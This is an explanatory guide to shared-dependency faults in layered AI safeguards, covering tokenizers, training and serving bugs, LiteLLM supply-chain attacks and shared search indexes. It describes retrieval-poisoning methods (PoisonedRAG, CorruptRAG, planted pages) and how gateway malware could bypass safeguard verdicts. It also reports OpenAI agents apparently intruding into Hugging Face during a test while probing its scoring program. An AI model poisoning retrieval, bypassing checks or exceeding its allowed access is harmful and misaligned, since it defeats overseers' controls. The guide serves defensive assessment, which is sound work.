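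If the provider of the hosted assistant doesn't publish its tokenizer, the company can ask the assistant to repeat strings that models with A's tokenizer mishandle. Land and Bartolo did this with Mistral's hosted "medium" model. It failed on strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which fitted other evidence that it might derive from that model. Success would be much weaker evidence of a different tokenizer than failure is of a shared one, since the provider may have trained the assistant on text that contains those strings.

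The next step is to look for under-trained tokens in each safeguard. If the company has the weights, it can use Land and Bartolo's ranking to list suspect tokens. A classifier can't repeat a token on request, so the company should insert each suspect token into messages whose correct verdict it knows and see whether the classifier's verdict changes. For comparison, it should also try an ordinary word in the same place.

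The company can then compare the filter's list of failures with the classifier's. Land and Bartolo found 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B and 462 in the 70B version. If both sets were drawn at random from the vocabulary, they would share only about two tokens (556 × 462 ÷ 128,256). An overlap in the hundreds between the company's two lists would point to a common cause. The company should also search its own logs and documents for the tokens on both lists to see how often they occur.

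Deleting the merges that produce faulty tokens also breaks longer words built from those tokens. When Tang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.8-27B, the share of faulty tokens rose from 11.9% to 12.7%. Their method runs after the tokenizer and replaces each faulty token with a sequence of normal ones. It fixed 85% of faulty tokens on average. The replacements depend on the model's weights as well as its tokenizer, so the company would need a separate set for each safeguard.

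Finally, the company should compare the text that each layer receives. hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* recommends turning the tokens back into text just before they enter the model and reading the result. This can reveal a missing line break, a doubled start marker or the wrong template. It won't reveal a wrong splitting pattern, since "T" and "he" still join to make "The". To catch that error, the company has to compare its token numbers with those from the developer's own software.

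A small set of awkward messages is enough for both comparisons, if it includes accents, emoji, tabs, long runs of spaces, computer code and capital letters after quotation marks. Each safeguard should receive the whole message in the format its developer used in training, and the output classifier should receive exactly what the user will see. The company should rerun the set after every update to the engine, the libraries or the model files, because even a correct fix can change how the tokenizer splits a safeguard's text.

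## Checking shared software for bugs and compromised releases

In the example, all three safeguards share one inference engine and one gateway. The assessor needs to know how a fault in this software or the packages it loads could affect several safeguards, and how anyone would notice the fault.

| Event | How it reaches several safeguards | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Silent defect | Developers train or run them with the same faulty version | Normal-looking results that are slightly wrong |
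| Copied security flaw | Developers of different packages reuse the same code | Nothing, until someone reports or exploits the flaw |
| Malicious release | Installers fetch the new version automatically | Often nothing, because the software still works |
| Hosting outage | Several services depend on one host or network | Errors within seconds or minutes |

Reports of security flaws, malicious releases and outages mostly describe vulnerable code, stolen credentials or lost service. None of these shows that a safeguard approved something harmful, which is the event in the company's fault tree. The assessor has to identify what else would need to happen for one of these problems to cause that event.

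### An averaging error in training libraries

Training software usually processes a batch of examples and then adjusts the weights once to reduce the average loss on those examples. If the batch doesn't fit in memory, the software splits it into groups, adds up the groups' gradients and then adjusts the weights. This method, called gradient accumulation, should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once. In October 2024 Daniel Han of Unsloth showed that several popular libraries gave a different result. Hugging Face confirmed the fault in its Transformers library and released a fix.

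The libraries averaged the loss within each group and then averaged the groups, even when one group contained far more text than another. Take a batch of two groups:

| Group | Answer tokens | Average loss per token | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.0 | 30 |
| 2 | 90 | 1.0 | 90 |

The correct average is (30 + 90) ÷ 100 = 1.2, but the faulty method gives (3.0 + 1.0) ÷ 2 = 2.0. The error also changes what the model learns, because every token should have a weight of 1/100. Under the faulty method, a token in group 1 has a weight of 1/20 and a token in group 2 has a weight of 1/180, so a group 1 token counts nine times as much as a group 2 token.

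Suppose a developer trains a filter to answer "safe" to harmless messages and to write a paragraph of reasons for harmful ones. Groups of mostly harmless messages contain few answer tokens, so the error gives each of those tokens too much weight, and the filter may become biased towards answering "safe". The error disappears if every verdict is one token long and the groups are of equal size. Two filters trained with the same library could therefore share this bias without sharing a base model or training data, while a third trained with that library could be free of it.

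The 2024 demonstrations compared losses and trained weights but didn't test whether any filter missed more harmful messages as a result. Updating the library doesn't fix a model already trained with the old version, so the inventory should also record which version of the training software produced each safeguard.

### Serving faults that change the answers

Software can also worsen the output of a model whose weights are fine. In a September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic described three overlapping faults that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and early September.

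One fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Later requests from the same user tended to go to the same wrong server, so even when the average was 0.8%, most requests went wrong for a small group of users. If a provider routed requests from a customer's filter and classifier in this way, both could fail at the same time.

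Another fault, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer, such as Thai characters in English text.

The third bug came from a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. The serving software chooses each token from among the most probable candidates. Anthropic had been using a workaround for an earlier precision problem, in which parts of the calculation could identify different tokens as the most probable. Removing the workaround exposed a separate bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the top candidates. The method sometimes returned wrong results, depending on the batch size and the model's configuration, so the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

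A fault like this could be serious for a classifier that answers in one word. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 95% and the software drops the most likely word, the classifier answers "safe". Anthropic's account concerns the quality of ordinary answers and includes no case like this. The company's usual evaluations had not clearly detected the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

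Amazon also hosts Claude on its Bedrock service, which two of the three faults never reached, as Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* points out. Running the same weights in two places can therefore keep a serving fault from affecting both copies, but it doesn't protect against faults in the weights.

A gateway can also introduce silent defects. In July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, moved the system messages in some requests to a different position. According to LiteLLM, the answers stayed correct, but providers could no longer reuse earlier computation. Customers who reported the problem saw reuse fall from about 90% to between 25% and 45%. The main symptom was their daily spending, which doubled or tripled. Moving a safeguard's instructions might do more harm, which is another reason to compare the text that each layer receives.

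To look for serving faults, the company can send each safeguard a fixed set of messages with known verdicts every day. It should record the probability of each verdict, because a drop from 99% to 70% is a warning sign even if the verdict is still "unsafe". It should send the set to every server, in batches of several sizes. A second installation with a different engine can provide reference answers, as Transformers did for the doubled start marker.

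### Unsafe code copied between inference engines

Inference engines often split their work among processes that exchange messages. In *ShadowMQ*, published by the security company Oligo in November 2025, Avi Lumelsky traced one unsafe way of receiving these messages through several engines. The receiving process used pickle, Python's format for storing objects, to unpack whatever arrived on a network connection. A pickle can contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens it, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the server.

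Lumelsky first found the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. Developers had copied files from one project to another, and a comment in SGLang's code named vLLM as the source. Most of the projects had fixed or replaced the code by the time he published, but he reported that Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and that SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

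Copying makes this kind of flaw hard to find in an inventory. When two engines load the same faulty package, both list its name and version, but engines that contain the same copied lines may have no package in common. Each copy also needs its own fix. If the company moved its action checker from vLLM to SGLang in 2024 to make the checker more independent, the company might have kept the flaw.

LiteLLM acquired a command-injection flaw in 2026 through Anthropic's software kit for connecting models to tools. An ordinary dependency list would have shown that LiteLLM used the kit. According to LiteLLM, attackers could exploit the flaw only if they had a valid key to its gateway.

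An attacker running code on the engine's server could change the verdicts of every model on it, but Oligo's findings are not evidence that anyone has used the flaw this way. The company can search its engine's source for the unsafe call, and it should read the security notices for rival engines as well as its own. Blocking outside traffic from the internal connection protects the safeguards even if some copies of the unsafe code remain.

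### The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM

A malicious release is one that someone has tampered with before users install it. LiteLLM, a gateway, had two in 2026. It is an attractive target because it holds the keys to many other services and many organisations use it. *Three's a Crowd* (2026), by the security company Wiz, found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments in Wiz's data.

The March attack began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities and that many projects run automatically when they build a release. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that on 19 March attackers changed the version labels on Trivy's add-on for the code-hosting site GitHub to point to a malicious release. The altered scanner collected credentials from the build systems that ran it.

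LiteLLM's build system used Trivy, through which the attackers apparently obtained an access token (a software credential) for publishing LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), written while the investigation was still under way, presents the connection with Trivy as what the project believed.

On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, the public site where most developers get Python packages. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after. The source code on GitHub was clean, so reading it would not have revealed the attack. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes and had deleted them by 16:00 UTC, according to Dholakia and Jaff (2026) in *Security Townhall Updates*.

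The malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the affected part of the library. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that ran whenever Python started, even for a program that never used LiteLLM, as ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* describes. If the company had installed its gateway and input filter in the same Python environment, starting the filter would have run the malware. A diagram of requests wouldn't show this link.

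A mistake by the attackers helped expose them. The startup file launched another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and this repeated until one user's computer ran out of memory. The user investigated and published his findings. If the malware had worked as intended, it might have stayed available for longer.

In August, the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. An organisation whose domain appears in the archive may have had data leaked, but the domain's presence doesn't show whether the organisation used LiteLLM for a safeguard or whether that safeguard failed.

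### The October 2026 compromise

After March, LiteLLM tightened its release process. It began signing its Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. It also limited publishing to one account tied to a particular laptop in its office, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. An attacker still got past these measures in October.

The trouble had started on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the team quickly noticed the mistake and removed the file, but never revoked the key.

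On 10 October the attacker used that key to enter the agent system and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token gave full control over every repository and bypassed GitHub's usual request for a second proof of identity before sensitive changes. The attacker used it to run altered build jobs that collected more credentials, including two maintainers' tokens.

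The attacker first tried and failed to get a change to the release process approved in the ordinary way. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the protection and force the change through. After that, the release process took its code from a malicious repository called Berri-AI, which differed from the genuine BerriAI in name only by a hyphen.

The only remaining barrier was the approval from the office laptop. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish bug fixes more often, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

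The second approval added almost no protection because a single leaked key had led to all the tokens, although two approvals are nominally two safeguards under an AND gate. Keeping the old rule might not have helped either, since Jensen and Wang acknowledge that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed it.

The compromised LiteLLM release, version 1.107.0, was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October. The malicious Docker images remained available until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Checking the release's signature would not have revealed the problem, because LiteLLM's own process had built and signed it. Comparing the package with its source code would have, since GMO Flatt Security found three files in the package that were not in the source code on GitHub, according to ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026).

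In its first updates on the incident, LiteLLM instead suggested that the attacker had found the stolen tokens in the logs of an internal gateway, and several news reports repeated this. LiteLLM has since marked those updates as partly wrong and refers readers to Jensen and Wang's account. An assessor who recorded that first explanation in October would now have the wrong root cause on file.

On 15 November LiteLLM added that its new releases no longer depend on a stored signing key, which a thief could have taken. An attacker who controlled the release process could presumably still produce a valid signature.

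### What pinning, private copies and waiting protected

Pinning a package means fixing its exact version so that an installer cannot choose a newer one. In both attacks, pinning did much to determine whether users installed the compromised release.

| How an organisation got LiteLLM during the attack | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Installed the newest version from PyPI | Exposed | Exposed |
| Kept an earlier version that it had pinned | Not affected | Not affected |
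| Downloaded the official Docker image labelled "latest" | Not affected | Exposed |

In March the official Docker image was safe because its developers had pinned the packages inside it. In October the attacker replaced the image, and labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to the bad version. A customer who chose the official image because it had been safe in March would have been exposed to the October attack.

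Many organisations could have been exposed in March without choosing to install LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's notice, agent frameworks and other tools might have installed it as a dependency. If a company pins only the ten packages it knows about, an installer can still pick new versions of the hundred other packages those ten require.

Customers using LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected by the October attack. GMO Flatt Security says users of its service, which holds every new PyPI release for three days, were also protected. This is consistent with the timing, since the malicious version was available for less than two hours. A private copy of PyPI that fetches each new release automatically would not have helped.

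Waiting to install a release that fixes a security flaw leaves users exposed for longer. LiteLLM says that attackers can now use AI agents to work out an attack from a public fix before users have updated. It plans to give organisations the most urgent fixes privately before publishing them. For the company, waiting three days is a sensible default for routine releases, provided that someone has the authority to review an urgent fix and install it sooner.

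### What the October evidence shows about safeguards

Wiz put downloads of LiteLLM 1.107.0 at about 49,000, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) traces the figure to ClickPy, a source of PyPI download counts. The number of affected systems could be much lower, because one automated build can download a package many times. It could also be higher, though this is less likely, because a single download can end up on many servers.

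The evidence that the theft worked is stronger. Within hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz connected this with criminals who run AI services at their victims' expense. In a few cases the attacker also listed the users and access rights in the victim's account. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

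The malware also tried to copy the model providers' keys from the gateway's database. Researchers at the security firm Socket cautioned that the code shows what the attacker wanted but doesn't prove that the attack succeeded against any particular gateway.

None of these reports describes a filter that approved a harmful message because of the attack, but this could have happened. The malware stole credentials and could also load further code, according to *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* by Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) of Microsoft. It regularly checked a file on GitHub for the address of more code to run. The file was empty when Socket looked on 21 October, but the attacker could have added an address later. Code running on a gateway could skip a safeguard or replace its verdict with "safe".

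If the company had run 1.107.0, replacing its keys would deal with the theft, but it would also need to rebuild the servers from a clean copy because the malware would run again every time Python started. It should then put the messages from the affected period through the rebuilt safeguards, compare the new verdicts with those in the log, and explain any differences. Matching verdicts would be reassuring only if the company had kept the log where the gateway could not alter it.

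### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Base model A probably came from Hugging Face, so an intrusion there raises a similar question about the weights. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026. A few days later, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably carried out the attack from 11 to 13 July, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

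The agents' apparent motive gives no particular reason to expect that they tampered with models. But an intruder's aim is poor evidence about which files changed, so the motive isn't a reason to clear every model on the site. The break-in alone isn't a reason to record a fault against all of them either.

The company can answer the question for its own models. If it recorded the hash of A's weight file before 11 July, it only has to compare that with the hash of the file it uses now. For a model it first downloaded after that date, it needs an earlier hash from the developer or from another organisation with an older copy. A hash from the download page isn't enough, because someone who replaced the file might have replaced the hash too. The company should also compare hashes for the tokenizer and any code that comes with the model.

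### Outages of shared hosting

On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, cut off many users of ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. The two assistants are made by rival companies and run on different models. According to Cloudflare's report, a change to database permissions had doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. The file then exceeded a fixed limit in the software that loaded it, and the software crashed.

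The bot detector is itself a safeguard, and this fault made it fail in two ways. Customers on Cloudflare's newer system received errors. On the older system, traffic kept flowing, but the detector gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites with a rule to block low scores blocked real people. If a website's rule had treated zero as safe, the same fault would have let every bot in.

Simultaneous outages don't always have a common cause. The newsletter Tech Trenches reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026 but identifies no link between them. An assessor should record the overlap and list the cause as unknown. The newsletter also describes a clearer case of a common cause from October 2025, when a fault in one Amazon region took down services whose main and backup copies were both there. A fallback model can also fail at the same time as the main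 one. On 25 October 2026, five Claude models had errors at once, so switching from one of them to another would have achieved little.

If an outage stops both the assistant and its safeguards, the assistant does nothing that needs checking. But in the example, the provider hosts the assistant and the company runs the safeguards on its own servers. If those servers fail and the safeguards fail open, the assistant could keep running unchecked. The outage reports describe lost service but rarely mention what happened to unanswered checks, so they can't show how many safeguards failed open.

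Slow or misleading failures are harder to handle than clean ones. In April 2026 LiteLLM found that its gateway could freeze for 30 to 120 seconds when its database became unreachable. The frozen gateway could not answer health checks, so the supervising software treated it as failed and terminated it. In September an unrelated bug repeatedly crashed one customer's gateways over two days. The crashes happened only because a model provider and a supporting database were failing at the same time, so testing one outage at a time would have missed the bug.

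### The order of checks

The company can't pin a package that it hasn't found, so the dependency list has to come first. The later checks build on it.

1. **Direct and indirect dependencies.** The company should export the list of installed packages from each running safeguard, the gateway, the training environment and the build system. It should include packages that other packages brought in. A product name is a poor guide here. When attackers compromised Mistral AI's Python package in May 2026, LiteLLM was unaffected although it connects to Mistral's models, because it doesn't use that package. The company should also list packages that are installed but idle, since the October malware ran without anyone loading LiteLLM.

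2. **Pinning.** Every package on the list needs an exact version and a hash, including the indirect ones. Docker images need a hash too, because a label such as "latest" can lead to a different image tomorrow. The same goes for build tools. The attackers in March moved Trivy's existing version labels, so a project could have named an exact version of the add-on and still received the malicious code.

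3. **Update timing.** The company should find out what triggers each update and how soon a new release reaches each safeguard. If one nightly job updates all three, a bad release reaches them all by morning. A delay of a few days would have been long enough to avoid both LiteLLM attacks, and updating the safeguards in stages limits the damage from a bad release that stays up for longer.

4. **Shared keys.** For each server, someone should write down every key that a program running there could read, and what each key can do. One key that can change the settings of all three safeguards is a coupling factor even if the safeguards share no other software. The gateway's master key deserves special attention. When Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, reported on a scan of about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways open to the internet, nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login at all. The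 research also found that someone with access could take over the server through a feature for adding custom safeguards. Keys can leak through logs as well, as LiteLLM discovered in March 2026 when some custom safeguards caused it to record them in plain text. After any leak, the company should try the old key and confirm that it no longer works.

5. **Behaviour on failure.** In a test system, the company should stop each shared service in turn while a known harmful message is on its way, and note whether the message gets through. It should repeat the test with slow replies, with malformed replies, with an expired key and with two services down together. The last part of the test is to restore the service and send the message again, because a gateway that switched to a fallback or skipped a check during the outage may not switch back.

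## Checking shared search services and document collections

In the company's table, the assistant and the action checker also share the retrieval corpus and its embedding model. Suppose someone edits an internal page to list an outsider's email address as the contact for the company's auditor. An employee asks the assistant to send the auditor some customer records. The assistant finds the page and drafts an email to that address. The action checker looks up the address in the same documents, finds the same page and approves the email. Confidential records leave the company even though both models worked as their developers intended.

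Systems that search the web can share an index without their users knowing, because suppliers often say little about where their search results come from.

### How retrieval works

Retrieval starts before anyone asks a question. A program called a crawler downloads pages, and other software cuts them into passages and stores them in an index. The embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers. When a question arrives, four things happen:

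1. The assistant rewrites the question as one or more search queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks about cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, depending on the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025".
2. The embedding model turns the query into a list of numbers too, and the search software scores passages by how similar their numbers are to the query's.
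3. The software selects the passages with the highest scores.
4. It adds those passages to the model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a text T for a question Q as

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where f_Q and f_T are the embedding models for questions and texts (often the same model) and Sim measures how similar the two lists of numbers are. The system retrieves the k texts with the highest scores.

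Two systems can share a part at several of these steps:

| Shared part | How the sharing comes about | Fault that could affect both |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriting | The same model writes the queries | Both searches leave out an important date |
| Index | Both suppliers buy results from one search company | Both find the same planted page |
| Embedding model | Both suppliers use the same published model | A misleading passage ranks high in both searches |
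| Source | Two separate indexes both include Wikipedia | Both quote the same wrong article |

The embedding model matters more in newer systems. According to Microsoft's *Grounding at scale*, older search systems mostly matched words first, then used embeddings to reorder the results. Web IQ, the search service for AI systems that Microsoft launched in June 2026, uses embeddings from the start, so later steps can only partly make up for a distinction that the embedding model misses. Microsoft has also publicly released its Harrier embedding models. A company that searched its own documents with Harrier might therefore share ranking errors with a web assistant, even if the two had no documents in common.

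### Search providers behind the main assistants

The name of a product's model doesn't show which index the product searches. Microsoft's Copilot lets users choose Claude to write the answer but still searches Bing, according to the web design agency Connective. Goodie, a marketing firm, reports that Yahoo Scout also combines Claude with Bing. Two products can therefore share an index without sharing a model, or the reverse.

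ChatGPT's sources are the hardest to identify. OpenAI's general help page mentions only "other search providers". OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* says that business and university versions may send queries to Bing, but healthcare workspaces don't use Bing. Microsoft states that the infrastructure behind Web IQ serves both ChatGPT and Copilot.

Outside firms have tried to work out where ChatGPT's search results come from. In July, the search marketing agency Resoneo (2026) examined 424 answers from free ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's own index, known internally as Labrador, supplied all the results for stable facts, local businesses and products. For questions whose answers change within a day, such as last night's scores, half the results came from Google. Peec AI's *Where ChatGPT search results come from*, published in September, identifies at least eight outside providers besides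 Labrador, including Web IQ and companies that copy Google's results. Both firms sell services to businesses that want to appear in AI answers. Peec AI's evidence also comes partly from undocumented labels in the data from ChatGPT's servers, and OpenAI could change those labels without notice.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes a list of its subprocessors, the outside companies that handle its customers' data. A July 2026 copy kept by ConductAtlas (2026) names Brave Search and TurboPuffer under web search. Willison (2025) had earlier asked Claude to search for pelican facts and reported in *Anthropic Trust Center* that its ten cited results exactly matched Brave's. The results may no longer match, because Anthropic added TurboPuffer, a search database, in May 2026. TurboPuffer's role in Claude's search is not public, according to Xponent21's *What is turbopuffer?* *The engines that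 cite the web* reports that Anthropic also runs its own crawler for a search index.

Brave supplies other developers too. In *The Startup Powering Perplexity, Meta's AI Search*, Huang lists Meta, Perplexity, Mistral and Cohere among the companies that have used Brave's search or bought access to its index, though that list may have changed. If a firm used Claude to check a Mistral assistant, both could have been searching Brave's index.

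| Assistant | Known or reported source of web results | Undisclosed or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's own index, Microsoft, copied Google results and others | Which source supplies a particular answer |
| Claude | Brave Search | What TurboPuffer and Anthropic's own crawler contribute |
| Copilot | Microsoft's Bing and Web IQ | How the two divide the work |
| Gemini and Google's AI Overviews | Google's own index | How Google chooses pages for an answer |
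| Perplexity | Its own index, perhaps with Google, Bing or Brave | The current mix |
| Grok | Posts on X and web results | How much of the web index is its own |

The last three rows are based mostly on marketing firms' overviews, and these can be wrong. Goodie, for example, says that Anthropic has not publicly confirmed its use of Brave, but Brave is on Anthropic's own list. An assessor should ask each supplier in writing and record the answer separately for every product and subscription level.

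### How quickly a false page takes effect

A false page in a search index can affect every model that searches the index as soon as the page ranks highly for a query, while one in a training corpus may take months to affect a safeguard. Microsoft says its newest index can make new content searchable within a few milliseconds, so most of the delay is probably the wait for the crawler.

Removing a false claim can work just as quickly, since nobody has to retrain a model. But taking down the original page may not be enough. Peec AI's *ChatGPT caches pages instead of fetching them live* reports that ChatGPT works from stored copies, and OpenAI confirms that some restricted workspaces use stored results. Other indexes may update at different times, and other sites may have copied the claim. After a correction, the company should keep asking the question in each system until the false answer stops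 appearing.

The speed also makes these faults hard to investigate. If a false page was online for one afternoon, an assessor who repeats the question a week later may get the right answer from both the assistant and its checker. The company can reconstruct what happened only if it saved the retrieved passages with each answer.

### Experiments with corrupted document collections

Zou and colleagues were the first to measure how easily planted texts can control the answers of a system that retrieves texts from a collection. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the collection. In their main setting, the attacker can't read the collection or query either the embedding model or the language model.

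A planted text must score high enough for the system to retrieve it, and it must lead the model to give the false answer. These requirements can conflict, since a copy of the question would score very well but contain no answer. The researchers therefore built each text from two parts, P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ means that one part follows the other. They first wrote I so that a model with only I as its source would give the false answer, then added S to make the whole text resemble the question.

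In one dataset, planting five texts per targeted question among 2,681,468 genuine ones made the system give the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions. Five earlier attack methods tested for comparison stayed below 70%. Rewording the questions and screening out unusual text did not provide enough protection.

This success rate describes one system at a time, but two systems with a rate this high would usually fail on the same questions. If an assistant and its checker searched the same collection and each gave the attacker's answer on 97% of the questions, both would give it on at least 94%, because each would avoid it on only 3%.

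Zou and colleagues also considered an attacker who has the embedding model's weights. This is realistic when a system uses a published model, as Nvidia's ChatRTX does by default. The attacker can then adjust S until the text scores highly. The same text will probably score highly in any other system that uses that embedding model.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack, CorruptRAG, which plants only one text per question and still outperformed existing attacks. If a system retrieves five passages, five planted texts could fill every place, while a single one may have to override four accurate passages. But a single text is easier to slip into a company's documents and harder for a reviewer to notice.

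*RevPRAG* (2024) checks the model's activations for signs of poisoning. The company could try this on the safeguards it runs itself but not on its hosted assistant.

In these experiments, the planted text is already in the collection. An attacker on the open web also has to get a page crawled, get it past spam filters and have it rank above competing pages, and Microsoft's index covers trillions of pages. The results therefore apply better to a company wiki that many people can edit than to a large search engine.

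### Audits of the Pravda network

Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, call this a deliberate effort to influence what AI systems retrieve. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading AI assistants had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to United24 Media, all ten repeated some of the claims, and seven cited Pravda sites directly.

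Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate a month later. They put 13 questions to four assistants, using four separate instances of each assistant in both Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants | 10 | 4 |
| False claims | 15 from the Pravda network | 5 from NewsGuard, 5 others found only in Pravda stories, 3 that reputable media had widely debunked |
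| Wording | No full set of prompts released | Direct yes-or-no questions with a request for sources, all published |
| Answers that supported the claim | 33.5% | 5% |

In NewsGuard's test, 48.2% of all answers debunked the claim and 18.2% were inconclusive, according to The Decoder. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get around the assistants' safety filters, and for counting claims that an assistant had flagged as disinformation. The Decoder's breakdown lists debunked claims separately, but NewsGuard didn't release its coding rules, so outsiders can't check how it classified borderline answers.

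The three widely debunked claims lowered the academic rate, but they can't explain the gap. The other ten questions produced 320 answers, so even if all 21 false answers were among them, the rate would be only 6.6%. The rest of the difference must come from the wording, the scoring, the choice of assistants and claims, or changes made between the two audits. Neither figure is suitable as a general error rate.

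Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the Pravda citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. The assistants they tested cited the network in 34 answers, all to the ten narrower questions. An assistant could find plenty of reliable coverage on whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, but much less on whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers argue that if flooding the web had worked, the citations would have appeared across all types of question.

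That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a flood of articles might have most of its effect on subjects that no other source covers. The researchers acknowledge that a campaign could target such gaps, though they think Pravda republishes too indiscriminately for that. They also call their study preliminary. For an assessor of shared dependence, the gap matters more than the motive, because two systems searching an index with only one page on a subject will probably both retrieve it, whether it is propaganda or an honest mistake.

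Citation rates also varied widely around the average. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the Pravda network, and Grok cited it 6 times. Copilot made the other 28 citations, which appeared in 35% of its 80 answers to the narrower questions. Yet Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers. Shared sources and errors therefore need separate counts, because most of the errors in this study came without a Pravda citation and most of Copilot's citations came in answers that weren't false.

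Several assistants supported false claims in response to the same questions. Alyukov and colleagues take this as evidence that the models weren't inventing claims at random, since different models would be unlikely to make up the same thing. Similar search results could have caused this, but so could similar training data.

The same material can enter separate indexes through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly used Pravda sites as sources. It also found Pravda content in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, the two assistants that never cited the network in the later audit. If a company bought search from both Google and Brave, both services would still include Wikipedia.

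### Tests with a planted page

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a page on his website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He invented a championship in South Dakota and put himself first. Within 24 hours, Google's AI products and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, as he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Claude did not repeat it, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

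There are at least two possible reasons for the difference. Claude's search may not have returned the page, or Claude may have received it and treated it as unreliable. The first would show only that Claude searched a different index, which might well contain the next false page. The second would be a better reason to use Claude as a checker. The published accounts don't establish which happened, so the assessor needs to see what each system retrieved as well as what it answered.

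Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival page that named her as champion, but the assistant she tried to influence still named Germain. Germain thinks his claim had gained support from other pages, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. Publishing a correction may therefore help a false claim rank.

Germain chose a subject that no other pages covered. He also found that companies were using similar pages to influence answers about health products and personal finance. A safeguard that checks an unfamiliar supplier similarly has few independent sources if the supplier wrote most of the pages about itself.

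Testers can also plant pages to find out which index a system uses. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes a test in which two people published pages about terms they had invented, and Google indexed the pages. The paid version of ChatGPT explained both terms, Perplexity found one, and free ChatGPT and Claude found neither. Aleyda Solis' *Confirmed* reports a similar test from July 2025, in which ChatGPT repeated Google's summary of a page that Bing had not yet indexed. These tests show that the free and paid versions of one product can search differently, but the tests are too old to show which index each version uses now.

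### Fact-checkers that search the same index

The company might add a fact-checker that searches the web for support for each factual claim in the assistant's answer. Suppose the hosted assistant uses Web IQ. Microsoft sells Web IQ as a service that works with any model, so the company could easily choose it for the fact-checker too. The two systems could then receive the same false page even if they have different base models, tokenizers and engines. The fact-checker might count that page as independent confirmation, although it is the assistant's own source.

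Suppose an AI assistant repeats a false claim from the web in 1 in 100 answers on a specialised subject, and a fact-checker with its own sources accepts 1 in 10 of those claims. Then 1 answer in 1,000 contains a false claim that the fact-checker has accepted. If the fact-checker searches the same index as the assistant and accepts 8 in 10 because it finds the same pages, the figure rises to 1 in 125.

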